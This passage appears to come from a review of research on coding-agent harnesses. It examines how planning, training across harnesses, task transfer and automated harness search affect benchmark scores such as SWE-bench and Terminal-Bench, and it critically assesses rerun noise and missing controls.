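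The researchers argue, partly by elimination, that planning habits explain the scores. All four harnesses run the same basic loop, so a model that can work in one should be able to work in the others, and the harnesses differ most visibly in planning. But the researchers acknowledge that the harnesses also differ in tool definitions, parsers, turn-taking and the handling of long histories. Habits in any of these areas could produce the same scores.

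A small test on the fine-tuned models gives the planning explanation only limited support. When the researchers asked Nebius's model and Nex-N1 to write a plan before starting, each gained about 2 points in both Claude Code and OpenCode. Each gain is within rerun noise, but four gains of similar size are unlikely to be entirely due to chance. Nebius's model scored 14 points lower in OpenCode than in OpenHands, and planning recovered 2.2 of those points. Nex-N1 scored 24 points lower, and planning recovered 1.8.

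### Plans from stronger models

The researchers then tested how much a good plan helps by keeping Claude Code and the model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct fixed and changing only the source of the plan.

| Source of the plan | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| The model itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% or 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

Claude Opus 4.5 has two scores because Claude Code sometimes sends minor tasks to a smaller model. Opus scored 54.2% when the researchers forced every call to use it and 56.0% when they let Claude Code select the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 57.8% under both settings.

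The 15-point gain from Sonnet's plans is far larger than rerun noise. Thangarajah and colleagues point out that it is also larger than SWE-Lego's 8.4-point drop from OpenHands to Claude Code, so poor planning could account for that drop. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the planner provides more than structure. It can explore the project for up to 500 turns before the weaker model starts work, and its plan may name the faulty file and describe the repair. Much of the gain could therefore come from the stronger model's diagnosis. Such a plan would probably help in any harness, so the gain is weak evidence about whether a model has the wrong habits for Claude Code.

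Even the 5.4-point gain from the model's own plans includes the benefit of the extra turns. A control in which the model explored for as long but wrote no plan would have separated the effect of the plans from that of the extra turns.

### Training on 576 issues in Claude Code

To see whether Qwen3-Coder-30B could learn to plan from a stronger open model, the researchers ran GLM-4.7 in Claude Code on issues from the SWE-Lego collection, where it first wrote a plan and then carried it out. They kept the 576 trajectories whose repairs passed the tests and used them to train two copies of Qwen3-Coder-30B by imitation, one on the planning phase only and the other on both planning and execution.

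In Claude Code without a plan, the planning-only copy rose from 42.8% to 53.8% and the other to 52.8%. Thangarajah and colleagues take the first result as evidence that the model absorbed implicit planning, since it improved without being asked for a plan. But the planning phase supplied 14,162 training samples, about 25 turns per issue, and most of those turns were presumably tool calls that explored the project, so the model practised using Claude Code's tools as well as its style of planning.

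When the copies wrote their own plans first, the planning-only copy's score fell by 0.6 points and the other's rose by 3.0. The researchers interpret this as a clean separation between the two kinds of planning. However, the 3.6-point difference between these changes is calculated from four noisy scores. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points for each score, the difference would have to reach about 5.9 points to be statistically significant.

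They then moved the copy that had seen both phases to other harnesses. Here it is next to its base model, with and without a self-written plan:

| Harness | Base, no plan | Trained, no plan | Gain | Base, own plan | Trained, own plan | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.0.76 (training) | 42.8 | 52.8 | +10.0 | 48.2 | 55.8 | +7.6 |
| OpenCode | 46.0 | 47.6 | +1.6 | 47.4 | 49.4 | +2.0 |
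| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4 | 39.2 | +3.8 | 37.2 | 42.4 | +5.2 |

A difference between two single runs must be at least roughly 3.3 to 4.2 points to exceed rerun noise, depending on whether the standard deviation comes from Shen and colleagues or Bjarnason and colleagues. The 10-point gain in Claude Code is well above this range, the 3.8-point gain in mini-SWE-agent is within it, and the 1.6-point gain in OpenCode is well below it. Averaging the gains with and without a plan reduces the noise. The average gain is 4.5 points in mini-SWE-agent, which is probably real, and 1.8 points in OpenCode, which could still be chance.

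Without a plan, the model kept 16% of its gain in OpenCode and 38% in mini-SWE-agent, each with a margin of error of more than 40 percentage points. These results are consistent with the model having learned a small transferable skill, but also with it keeping almost none of the gain in OpenCode and most of it in mini-SWE-agent.

The paper's headline gains are larger, at 3.4 points for OpenCode and 7.0 for mini-SWE-agent, because they compare the trained model using a plan with the base model using none. They therefore include whatever the base model would have gained from writing a plan. Thangarajah and colleagues also report that self-planning helps more after training. Its benefit grew by only 0.4 and 1.4 points in these two harnesses, and in Claude Code it fell from 5.4 points to 3.0.

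The trained model still worked in Claude Code 2.1.73, a newer version that changed the tool definitions, scoring 54.6% without a plan and 57.2% with one. Nobody ran the base model in that version, so the size of the remaining gain is unknown.

The most important missing control is a model trained on the same 576 issues without plans, which would also have learned from a stronger model's successful repairs. Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and the need for a version trained on deliberately poor plans. For now, their experiment gives stronger evidence that training in one harness helps most in that harness than it does that planning is the reason.

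### Reinforcement learning in each harness separately

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B separately in OpenHands, Claude Code and OpenCode, on the same 2,699 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tracked training progress on SWE-bench Verified and reported the best score reached.

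The experiment shows that a model develops different habits when trained in different harnesses. The starting model, the tasks and the context limit were the same, but the model's average output per attempt grew from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens in OpenHands and from about 41,000 to 51,000 in Claude Code. The experiment does not measure transfer, because each trained model ran only in its own harness.

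Du and colleagues also tested another developer's model, KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, against its base. It gained 3.4 points in Claude Code, the harness its developers had used for their published score, and lost 0.4 in OpenHands. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that a gain in one harness may not carry over to another. But their table also shows a gain of 4.2 points in OpenCode, and scores vary enough between reruns that all three results are compatible with a gain of 2 or 3 points in all three harnesses.

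### Practice in several harnesses

A developer can also train one model in many harnesses, hoping it learns what they have in common. Nex-N1 took this approach but still lost about half its score in OpenCode. However, its training set-ups ran in a single underlying system, and software then rewrote the trajectories into different formats, which probably gave the model less varied practice than working in several real coding harnesses.

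The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion for each token. Its training data include trajectories from real harnesses, among them SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands, Claude Code, Qwen Code and Terminus. In experiments with one harness at a time, more training data steadily improved the score in that harness, but the gains transferred poorly to others. A model trained in OpenHands did badly in SWE-agent, while training in SWE-agent transferred moderately well to OpenHands. The Qwen Team attributes this to OpenHands being highly specialised for software engineering.

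The team also varied the format of the tool calls. With the same amount of data and the same training method, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose as the number of formats increased. This is one of the few results that isolate a single feature of the harness, and it suggests that variety helps a model separate the choice of action from the syntax for expressing it.

Some strong models have trouble with unfamiliar syntax. In the Qwen Team's test of whether models follow the tool formats of five harnesses, GLM-4.7 followed one format 100% of the time and another 0% of the time. GPT-5.2 ranged from 14% to 84%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next from 83% to 98%. The team used in-house benchmarks like this one to guide Qwen3-Coder-Next's training, so that model's high scores are less informative than the variation among the others.

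The finished model's scores differ very little by harness on SWE-bench Verified and more on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Benchmark and harness | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | 70.6 | 78.2 | 76.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mini-SWE-agent | 71.1 | 77.8 | 68.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | 71.3 | 79.0 | 74.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Terminus 2 (XML replies) | 34.2 | 58.4 | 51.7 |
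| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Terminus 2 (JSON replies) | 36.2 | 57.3 | 51.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Code | 30.9 | 53.9 | 41.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen Code | 25.8 | 51.7 | 37.1 |

Qwen3-Coder-Next's training data also included trajectories from all three of these harnesses. This may explain why its scores on SWE-bench Verified are similar across them, so those scores don't show how well it would perform in a harness that was not used in training. Even with this training, the model scored 64.3% in OpenHands and 56.2% in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has repair tasks in several programming languages.

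Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, report gains on six outside benchmarks across three harnesses after reinforcement learning on expert-written tasks. The gains were therefore not confined to one harness. But the tasks changed as well as the harness, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain is retained when only the harness changes.

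### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in eight configurations

DeepSeek has published the broadest comparison of one trained model across harnesses. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes reinforcement learning in a single harness, across several versions of the same harness, and across different harnesses together. A control program outside each harness converts the interactions into a common record for training. DeepSeek also merges the parameters of models from separate runs and starts the next run from the merged model, to combine what the models learned in different harnesses.

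The company then tested the finished model in eight configurations, using the same tasks and sampling settings in each. DeepSWE is a benchmark of software engineering tasks, unrelated to the model DeepSWE-preview.

| Harness | Named in DeepSeek's account of training | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes | 69.8 | 88.0 |
| OpenCode | Yes | 65.5 | 85.0 |
| Pi | Yes | 66.2 | 86.1 |
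| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | Yes | 72.6 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | Yes | 70.5 | 85.8 |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC | Yes | 67.6 | 85.8 |
| Codex | No | 65.6 | 84.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | No | 74.2 | 90.3 |

The scores range from 65.5% to 74.2% on DeepSWE and from 84.1% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. With three attempts at each of 89 tasks and a 13% flip rate, the best and worst of eight equally good configurations would differ by about 4.4 points on Terminal-Bench by chance. The observed range is 6.5 points, so any real differences are probably modest. DeepSeek made eight attempts per task on DeepSWE, so chance is a less likely explanation for the 8.7-point range there.

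DeepSeek concludes that the model's skills do not depend on the conventions of any one harness. None of the eight scores shows a collapse like SWE-Lego's in OpenCode, which is good evidence that the model works in a wide range of harnesses. It is harder to tell whether its skills transfer to harnesses it was never trained in, because only Codex and mini-SWE-agent are missing from the account of training, and DeepSeek does not rule out having used them at some stage.

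Of those two harnesses, Codex produces the model's lowest score on Terminal-Bench and nearly its lowest on DeepSWE, while Mini-SWE-agent produces its highest score on DeepSWE and nearly its highest on Terminal-Bench. But Mini-SWE-agent closely resembles the Minimal mode of DeepSeek's own harness, which also gives the model a single bash tool. The model scores about the same in OpenCode, where it did train, as in Codex. So training in a harness does not guarantee a high score there, and the richer tool sets of Codex and OpenCode may suit this model less well.

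Updates to the same harness affect scores little by comparison. Across four versions of Claude Code, the model scored between 68.4% and 69.8% on DeepSWE and between 87.3% and 88.4% on Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek had trained it on several versions of Claude Code, so its training included this kind of variation.

The company doesn't report how the model scored in each of these harnesses before agent training, so nobody can calculate how much of the gain carried over. A more decisive experiment would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one in a single harness and the other in several, then test both in a harness that neither had used.

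### Training a model together with its harness

Some developers train a model for their own harness. OpenAI introduced GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 as a version of GPT-5 further optimised for agentic coding in Codex. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, announced its model Composer the following month and said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning with the tools of its own agent harness. Estimating how much of the gain a model retains in other harnesses requires knowing which harness it was trained in and how it scored in the others before and after the training.

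Joint training makes it easier to keep accurate records for reinforcement learning, which needs the exact tokens that the model generated and their probabilities. A harness may rewrite or shorten the history between turns, but a company that controls the harness can make its records match. Du and colleagues instead record the tokens at the server that runs the model, which lets them train in a harness they don't own, such as Claude Code, without changing it.

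A harness can also make new skills possible. DeepSeek's harness has an Agent Team mode, in which a lead agent can start other agents, send them messages and assign tasks on a shared board. The company trained the model to use these tools by rewarding it for finishing the task, adding a bonus for delegating and communicating, and penalising slow coordination. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild existing programs, the team reached the required standard in 30.0% of attempts after eight hours, compared with 20.4% for a single agent. These results are preliminary and compare the best configurations DeepSeek found. The ability to delegate may be real and useful, but the model can't use it in mini-SWE-agent, which has no tools for starting other agents.

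A model also doesn't always score highest in its own company's harness. Qwen3-Coder-Next had its lowest Terminal-Bench 2.0 score in Qwen Code, about 10 points below its score in Terminus 2. Both Claude models also scored lowest in Qwen Code, which suggests that it suits these tasks poorly regardless of the model. When a company sells a model and harness as one product, their joint score fairly describes what the customer gets, but it is a much poorer guide for someone who buys access to the model alone and runs it in another harness.

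## Experiments that move a fine-tuned model to a different task

Training a model to repair reported bugs may or may not help it write new functions, finish partly written ones, write tests or build libraries. Several experiments on this question change the harness as well as the task, which makes their results harder to interpret.

### Seven models on Django

Shibaev and colleagues, most of them at the software company JetBrains, chose Django for their tests because it supplies almost half of SWE-bench Verified. If tuning for that benchmark makes a model a better programmer, the model should also do better at other work on Django. They took a version of the project from April 2022 and built three tasks from its methods (functions that belong to a class):

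- **Writing.** The model gets the file with one method removed, plus the method's signature and a description, and writes the method.
- **Completion.** The model gets the file up to the middle of a method and writes the rest, without a description.
- **Repair.** The model gets a file with one faulty method and the error output from Django's tests, and returns a corrected method.

The test set has 359 methods with a median length of four lines. The tests for each method are those that failed when the method was replaced with a stub that returns nothing. The evaluation also includes 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming puzzles. Each model had one attempt per problem and answered in a single reply, without a harness.

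The seven models tested were public ones that other groups had tuned for issue repair. The table shows each model's change in score from its base model, in percentage points.

| Model | Base model | SWE-bench Verified | Writing | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
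| SWE-agent-LM-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | Qwen3-32B | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

OpenHands LM 32B solves 37.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 7.0% for its base model. On the Django repair task, which looks most similar to SWE-bench, it scores 13.9%, compared with 47.4% for the base model, or about 50 methods compared with 170. It is also worse than the base model at completion. Of its scores on writing and LiveCodeBench, one is slightly higher than the base model's and the other slightly lower.

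Outside SWE-bench, 18 of the 28 scores fell and 10 rose. Six of the seven models improved at writing methods, but six got worse at completing them and six got worse at repairing them.

Shibaev and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 32B themselves, each time on 3,180 examples of a single Django task. All six resulting models improved on the task they were trained on, by 5.3 to 23.1 points. On the other tasks, scores rose in 5 cases and fell in 13. The 32B model trained on completion gained 14.5 points on that task and lost 22.8 on repair. Training on repair helped most on other tasks, raising the writing score by 5.0 points in the larger model and 2.8 in the smaller one.

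Shibaev and colleagues argue from these results that the "meaning gap" between scores and claims has practical consequences. They accept that benchmarks separate weak models from strong ones, but think the scores are most misleading for choosing between models with similar results or between fine-tuned versions. The ranking of untuned models can also reverse from one task to another. Qwen3-32B is 16 points ahead of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench Verified but 17 points behind it on completion. The paper recommends suites of varied tasks for research models, open-ended assessments for frontier models, and user trials for models with one narrow purpose.

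### What the Django results support

Many of the 28 changes are too small to interpret. On the writing task, SWE-agent-LM-32B solved 239 methods and its base model solved 230, with 213 solved by both. So 26 methods flipped to a pass and 17 to a fail. With 43 flips, the standard deviation of the net change is √43 ≈ 6.6 methods, so a gain of nine could easily be chance. At that flip rate, a change has to exceed about 3.6 points to be significant. Thirteen changes do, and 11 of those are falls.

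OpenHands LM 32B and SWE-agent-LM-7B account for most of the losses, and they were the only models that sometimes ignored the required answer format. On the writing task, SWE-agent-LM-7B failed on 113 methods that the base model had solved because it wrapped its code in tags that the test software could not read. Across all seven models, 47% of the lost answers were formatting or parsing errors, and the rest were mistakes such as wrong results. Without those two models, scores on the three Django tasks fell by an average of only 1.6 points. The study is therefore better evidence that SWE-bench training failed to help with these tasks than that it did damage.

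The lack of a harness complicates the result further. Here are the full results of the comparison with SWE-agent, in which the smaller fine-tuned model did badly on the writing task without its harness:

| Model | No harness | SWE-agent, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (base) | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (base) | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 39.6% |

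The larger fine-tuned model does worse with the harness than without it. But with the harness, it beats its base model by 31 points on a task it was not trained for, which is almost as large as its gain on SWE-bench. So the training transferred to a new task when the model used the harness it was trained with.

Much of what transferred may be skill at operating SWE-agent. With 75 steps instead of ten, SWE-agent-LM-32B scored 63.5%, about the same as its base model with no harness. Nobody ran the base model with 75 steps, so part of the 31-point gain may come from finishing in fewer steps.

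The SWE-bench scores in the study come from the models' developers. DeepSWE-Preview's developers reported 42.2%, but Bjarnason and colleagues measured 34.4%, which would reduce its gain from 19 points to 11. Six of the seven models start from Qwen2.5-Coder, a 2024 model that could barely work as an agent before tuning. A stronger base model has less to learn about the harness, so the mix of skills behind its gains may be different.

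### New tasks for agents

Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025), in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, kept the models working as agents and changed the task. They tested models trained on issue repair on SWT-Bench, where the agent writes a test that reproduces a reported fault, and on Commit-0, where it builds a Python library from its bare beginnings. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-Gym*, extended the comparison. These are their pass rates in per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B after imitation on different collections:

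| Training collection | Trajectories | Issue repair (SWE-bench Verified) | Test writing (SWT-Bench Verified) | Library building (Commit-0 Lite) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | – | 7.0 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| SWE-Gym: issue repair | 491 | 20.6 | 2.8 | 9.6 |
| R2E-Gym: issue repair | 3,321 | 34.4 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| SWE-smith: issue repair | 5,016 | 40.2 | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Playground: mixed tasks | 704 | 31.2 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
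| Hybrid-Gym: code search and function writing | 4,470 | 32.4 | 16.9 | 13.5 |

Training on issue repair helped a little with building libraries, but training on two of the three collections cut the test-writing score by half or more. Test-writing tasks begin with a problem report, as repair tasks do, so a model trained only on repairs may try to fix the fault instead of writing a test for it. Neither study checked this explanation. The 7B versions show no such drop, but their base model solved under 1% of the test-writing tasks, so the score had little room to fall.

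The exception, SWE-smith, covers 128 software projects, while SWE-Gym covers 11 and R2E-Gym 10. That variety may have protected its model, but SWE-smith also had the most trajectories. Those trajectories came from SWE-agent and the two studies used OpenHands, so its model was probably also run in a new harness.

Transfer in the other direction was much stronger. Hybrid-Gym contains no issue repair, yet training on it raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 25.4 points. In three of its four tasks, the agent searches a project for a particular piece of code and leaves a comment there. In the fourth, it writes the missing body of a function. After training, the share of attempts in which the agent never repeated the same action three times in a row rose from 71% to 98%, and the share that changed the right file rose from 46% to 75%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from using the harness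 competently and finding the right code, which almost any work on a large project requires.

Training on a single search task could match training on repairs. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 12.8% on SWE-bench Verified after training on 500 function-search trajectories from Hybrid-Gym, and 10.6% after training on 491 repairs from SWE-Gym. However, the Hybrid-Gym trajectories came largely from newer teacher models, which may explain the difference.

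### SWE-RL and Kimi-Dev

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, found gains well outside issue repair. They trained Llama-3.3-70B at Meta with GRPO on past repairs from GitHub. The model worked without an agent loop, reading the problem report and the full text of the relevant files, then writing its changes in one reply. The reward was −1 for a malformed reply and otherwise between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the reply's text matched the maintainers' changes. They also trained a second copy of the model by imitation. The table gives scores in per cent.

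| Test | Base | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short functions) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (use of libraries), two versions | 28.4, 29.1 | 25.7, 24.3 | 28.4, 29.1 |
| CRUXEval, predicting a program's input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval, predicting a program's output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
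| MATH, lenient answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The gains of 11 and 14 points on CRUXEval's two tasks are the best evidence of transfer, because the model had not been fine-tuned on either. The other evidence is weaker. The paper's abstract lists library use among the improvements, but the library-use scores did not change. On MATH, the gain falls from 10.5 points to 2.8 when the grader accepts a second common way of marking the answer, so most of it came from answer formatting. The gain on HumanEval+ is six problems out of 164.

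Wei and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generalises and imitation narrows a model. The copy trained by imitation got worse on several tests, but it improved almost as much as the reinforcement learning copy at predicting outputs. The comparison also doesn't isolate the training method, because the two copies learned from different data. The imitation data combined synthetic reasoning and edits, based on the same repairs, with general coding and dialogue examples.

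In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the task of issue repair but changed the procedure. They first trained a 72-billion-parameter model for a fixed workflow, in which software asks it to find the faulty file, write a repair and write a test, each in a single reply. They then fine-tuned it on 5,016 trajectories from SWE-agent, after which it solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified as an agent.

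The researchers trained four versions of the model on the same agent trajectories to see what the workflow training had contributed: the original, one with further pre-training on about 150 billion tokens of mostly GitHub material, one that had also been trained to imitate written reasoning, and the final one after reinforcement learning. With about 100 trajectories, the final version matched the best score that the original reached with all 5,016. So skills learned from single replies carried over to agent work and made the agent training far more efficient.

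Before any agent training, however, the final version did worse in SWE-agent than the version without reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to the workflow's format. The model apparently had the skills but needed some practice in the new format to use them. Reinforcement learning also may not account for most of the gain, because the version with only the extra pre-training caught up after 200 trajectories.

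### Larger models and broader tasks

The most encouraging results come from more recent work on stronger models. Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 terminal tasks built by the company's experts. The reward was the share of requested checks that passed, but it dropped to zero if the agent broke any existing behaviour that the tests covered.

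| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

The interval for each benchmark is wide, but the pooled gain is 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0. SWE-Marathon differs most from the training tasks because it requires complete systems that take hours to build. Its result, an increase of four solved tasks from a baseline of one, is also the least certain. The other benchmarks resemble the training data in format, though DeepSWE requires larger features and Terminal-Bench 4.0 is much harder.

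Mehta and colleagues think the model learned to finish its work. On DeepSWE, the base model's median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 listed requirements, the base model wrote two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them where the instructions said and passed all 137 tests. This explanation fits the reward, but the researchers mainly read pairs of attempts in which the trained model succeeded and the base model failed. Such pairs will tend to show the trained model being more careful whatever caused the gain, so a fair check would also have to include tasks that only the base model solved.

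The company has also tested whether training on other kinds of work improves programming. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks with documents, spreadsheets and calendars. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 5.8 points, and the share of attempts in which it ran a formal test nearly doubled. The office tasks contained no coding knowledge, so that can't explain the gains. Ritchie and colleagues credit practice at keeping track of goals over long tasks, but call the causal link a hypothesis. Training a comparison model on short office tasks would have tested it.

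Other experiments found smaller effects. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), training Qwen3.5-27B to imitate about 10,300 trajectories from software repositories raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 47.0% to 50.0%, averaged over Claude Code and Terminus 2. The score rose in both harnesses, but a gain of three points on 89 tasks could be chance. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), reinforcement learning on about 4,000 terminal and repository tasks changed scores for competition maths and instruction following by less than half a point, and raised the LiveCodeBench score by 2.3 points.

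### Conditions that go with transfer

The models that kept or improved their other skills were more often trained by reinforcement learning. The models of Wei and Mehta are examples, as is DeepSWE-Preview, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone and is the only model in the Django study with more rises than falls. But DeepSWE-Preview also has a different base model from the other six. Hybrid-Gym shows that imitation can produce transfer too. None of these studies trained two copies of a model on the same tasks and changed only the training method.

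Larger models seem better at keeping formats apart, since SWE-agent-LM-7B lost the ability to answer in a plain code block and the 32B version kept it. But the 32B version was also trained on more trajectories (5,000 rather than 2,000), which may explain some of the difference.

The evidence for a broad mix of tasks is somewhat better. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on parts of their own collection. With 213 issue-repair trajectories, it solved 11.0% of SWE-bench Verified, and adding 280 trajectories of general project work did not change the score. Adding another 211 trajectories of test writing and library building raised it to 17.0%. The first addition had not helped, so the kind of data probably mattered, although a model trained on 704 repair trajectories would have been a better comparison. The full mix also did best on the other two benchmarks.

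In the clearest controlled test, Xie and colleagues changed their function-search trajectories only so that the agent gave its information in a message instead of writing it into the file as a comment. The benefit for SWE-bench collapsed. Training on LiveCodeBench puzzles also transferred poorly, even though they were placed in an otherwise empty project with the same tools. Both tests used only 50 easy SWE-bench tasks, enough to detect a collapse but not a modest difference. The results suggest that training helps with a new task when both require the same actions, such as searching a large project and editing its files, even if the purpose of the work is different.

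## Experiments that tune the harness and test it on held-out tasks

A developer can raise a benchmark score without training the model, by revising the prompts, tools and control code around it. People do this by hand, and since 2025 researchers have also given the job to coding agents. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, define the aim as finding

*H*\* = arg max_H E[*r*(*τ*, *x*)],

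the harness *H* with the highest average reward *r* when a fixed model attempts tasks *x* and produces trajectories *τ*. A search can estimate that average only from its development tasks, the ones it runs to decide which changes to keep.

### The search loop

Meta-Harness works as follows:

1. A coding agent (Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6) writes a new version of the harness.
2. The new version runs on the development tasks with the fixed model.
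3. The system saves the version's code, score and full trajectories in a folder, next to those of every earlier version.
4. The coding agent searches the folder for the causes of failures and writes the next version.
5. After a set number of rounds, the system keeps the best version. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds.

Letting the coding agent read the failures makes a large difference. In a text classification task, the best harness scored 56.7% on the development data when the agent could read the trajectories, 41.3% when it saw only code and scores, and 38.7% when it saw code, scores and written summaries.

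*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first well-known system of this kind for coding agents. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial, but it tests changes on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof. The agent began with a shell and a simple editing tool. In each of 80 rounds, a version of the agent read its own benchmark logs, proposed a feature and added it to its own code. The system tried each new version on 10 tasks first and gave more tasks to those that did well. It kept every version that could still edit code, because a mediocre version may lead to a good one.

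The agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. The additions included better editing tools and a step in which the agent reviewed its own solutions. Zhang and colleagues report that these changes also helped with other models and on other benchmarks. Both gains, however, were measured on the benchmarks that guided the search, and the bare starting harness left a lot of room for improvement.

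A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses which versions to develop further by how well their descendants perform, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) then changed what the agent reads before it edits itself. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed trajectory, but this one usually shows it two, either from one version on different tasks or from two versions on the same task.

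A simplified model shows why this might help. Suppose a harness has 100 features, each task depends on five of them, and a single faulty feature causes the failures. After one failure, a random guess among the five is right 20% of the time. If a second failure has the same cause, the faulty feature must be one that both tasks depend on. The two tasks share on average 1 + 4²/99 ≈ 1.16 features, so a random guess among those is right at least 86% of the time. In practice the agent can't be sure that two failures share a cause, but if they do, the fix is less likely to help only one task.

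### Held-out tasks from the same benchmark

In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) split Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 development tasks and 53 held-out tasks. Their system, Arbor, keeps a tree of ideas for improving the harness. One agent manages the tree, and others each build and test a single idea. For comparison, the researchers gave Codex (with GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.6) the same starting harness and the same 48 hours.

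| Harness tuned by | Development tasks, before | After | Held-out tasks, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbor | 58.3% | 72.2% (+13.9) | 69.8% | 77.4% (+7.5) |
| Claude Code | 58.3% | 75.0% (+16.7) | 69.8% | 71.7% (+1.9) |
| Codex | 58.3% | 63.9% (+5.6) | 69.8% | 73.6% (+3.8) |

Claude Code achieved the largest gain on the development tasks and the smallest on the held-out ones, as would be expected from overfitting. But the held-out gains are only four tasks for Arbor, one for Claude Code and two for Codex. With a 13% flip rate, the difference between two single runs on 53 tasks must be about 9.7 points, or just over five tasks, to be significant, so all three gains could be chance.

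Jin and colleagues say they averaged three runs of each method unless otherwise specified. However, every score in the table corresponds to a whole number of tasks, which would be very unlikely for averages of three runs. The Terminal-Bench scores therefore probably come from single runs.

Arbor also used its held-out tasks to choose between versions, so they were not fully held out. A new version replaced the current best only if it scored higher on these 53 tasks, which happened three times. This check guards against changes that help only on the development tasks, but it also favours versions that got lucky on the held-out ones. If the original and three equally good candidates each ran once on 53 tasks, the best score would be about 3.6 points too high on average, which is nearly half of the reported gain. A third set of tasks, used once at the end, would have avoided this bias.

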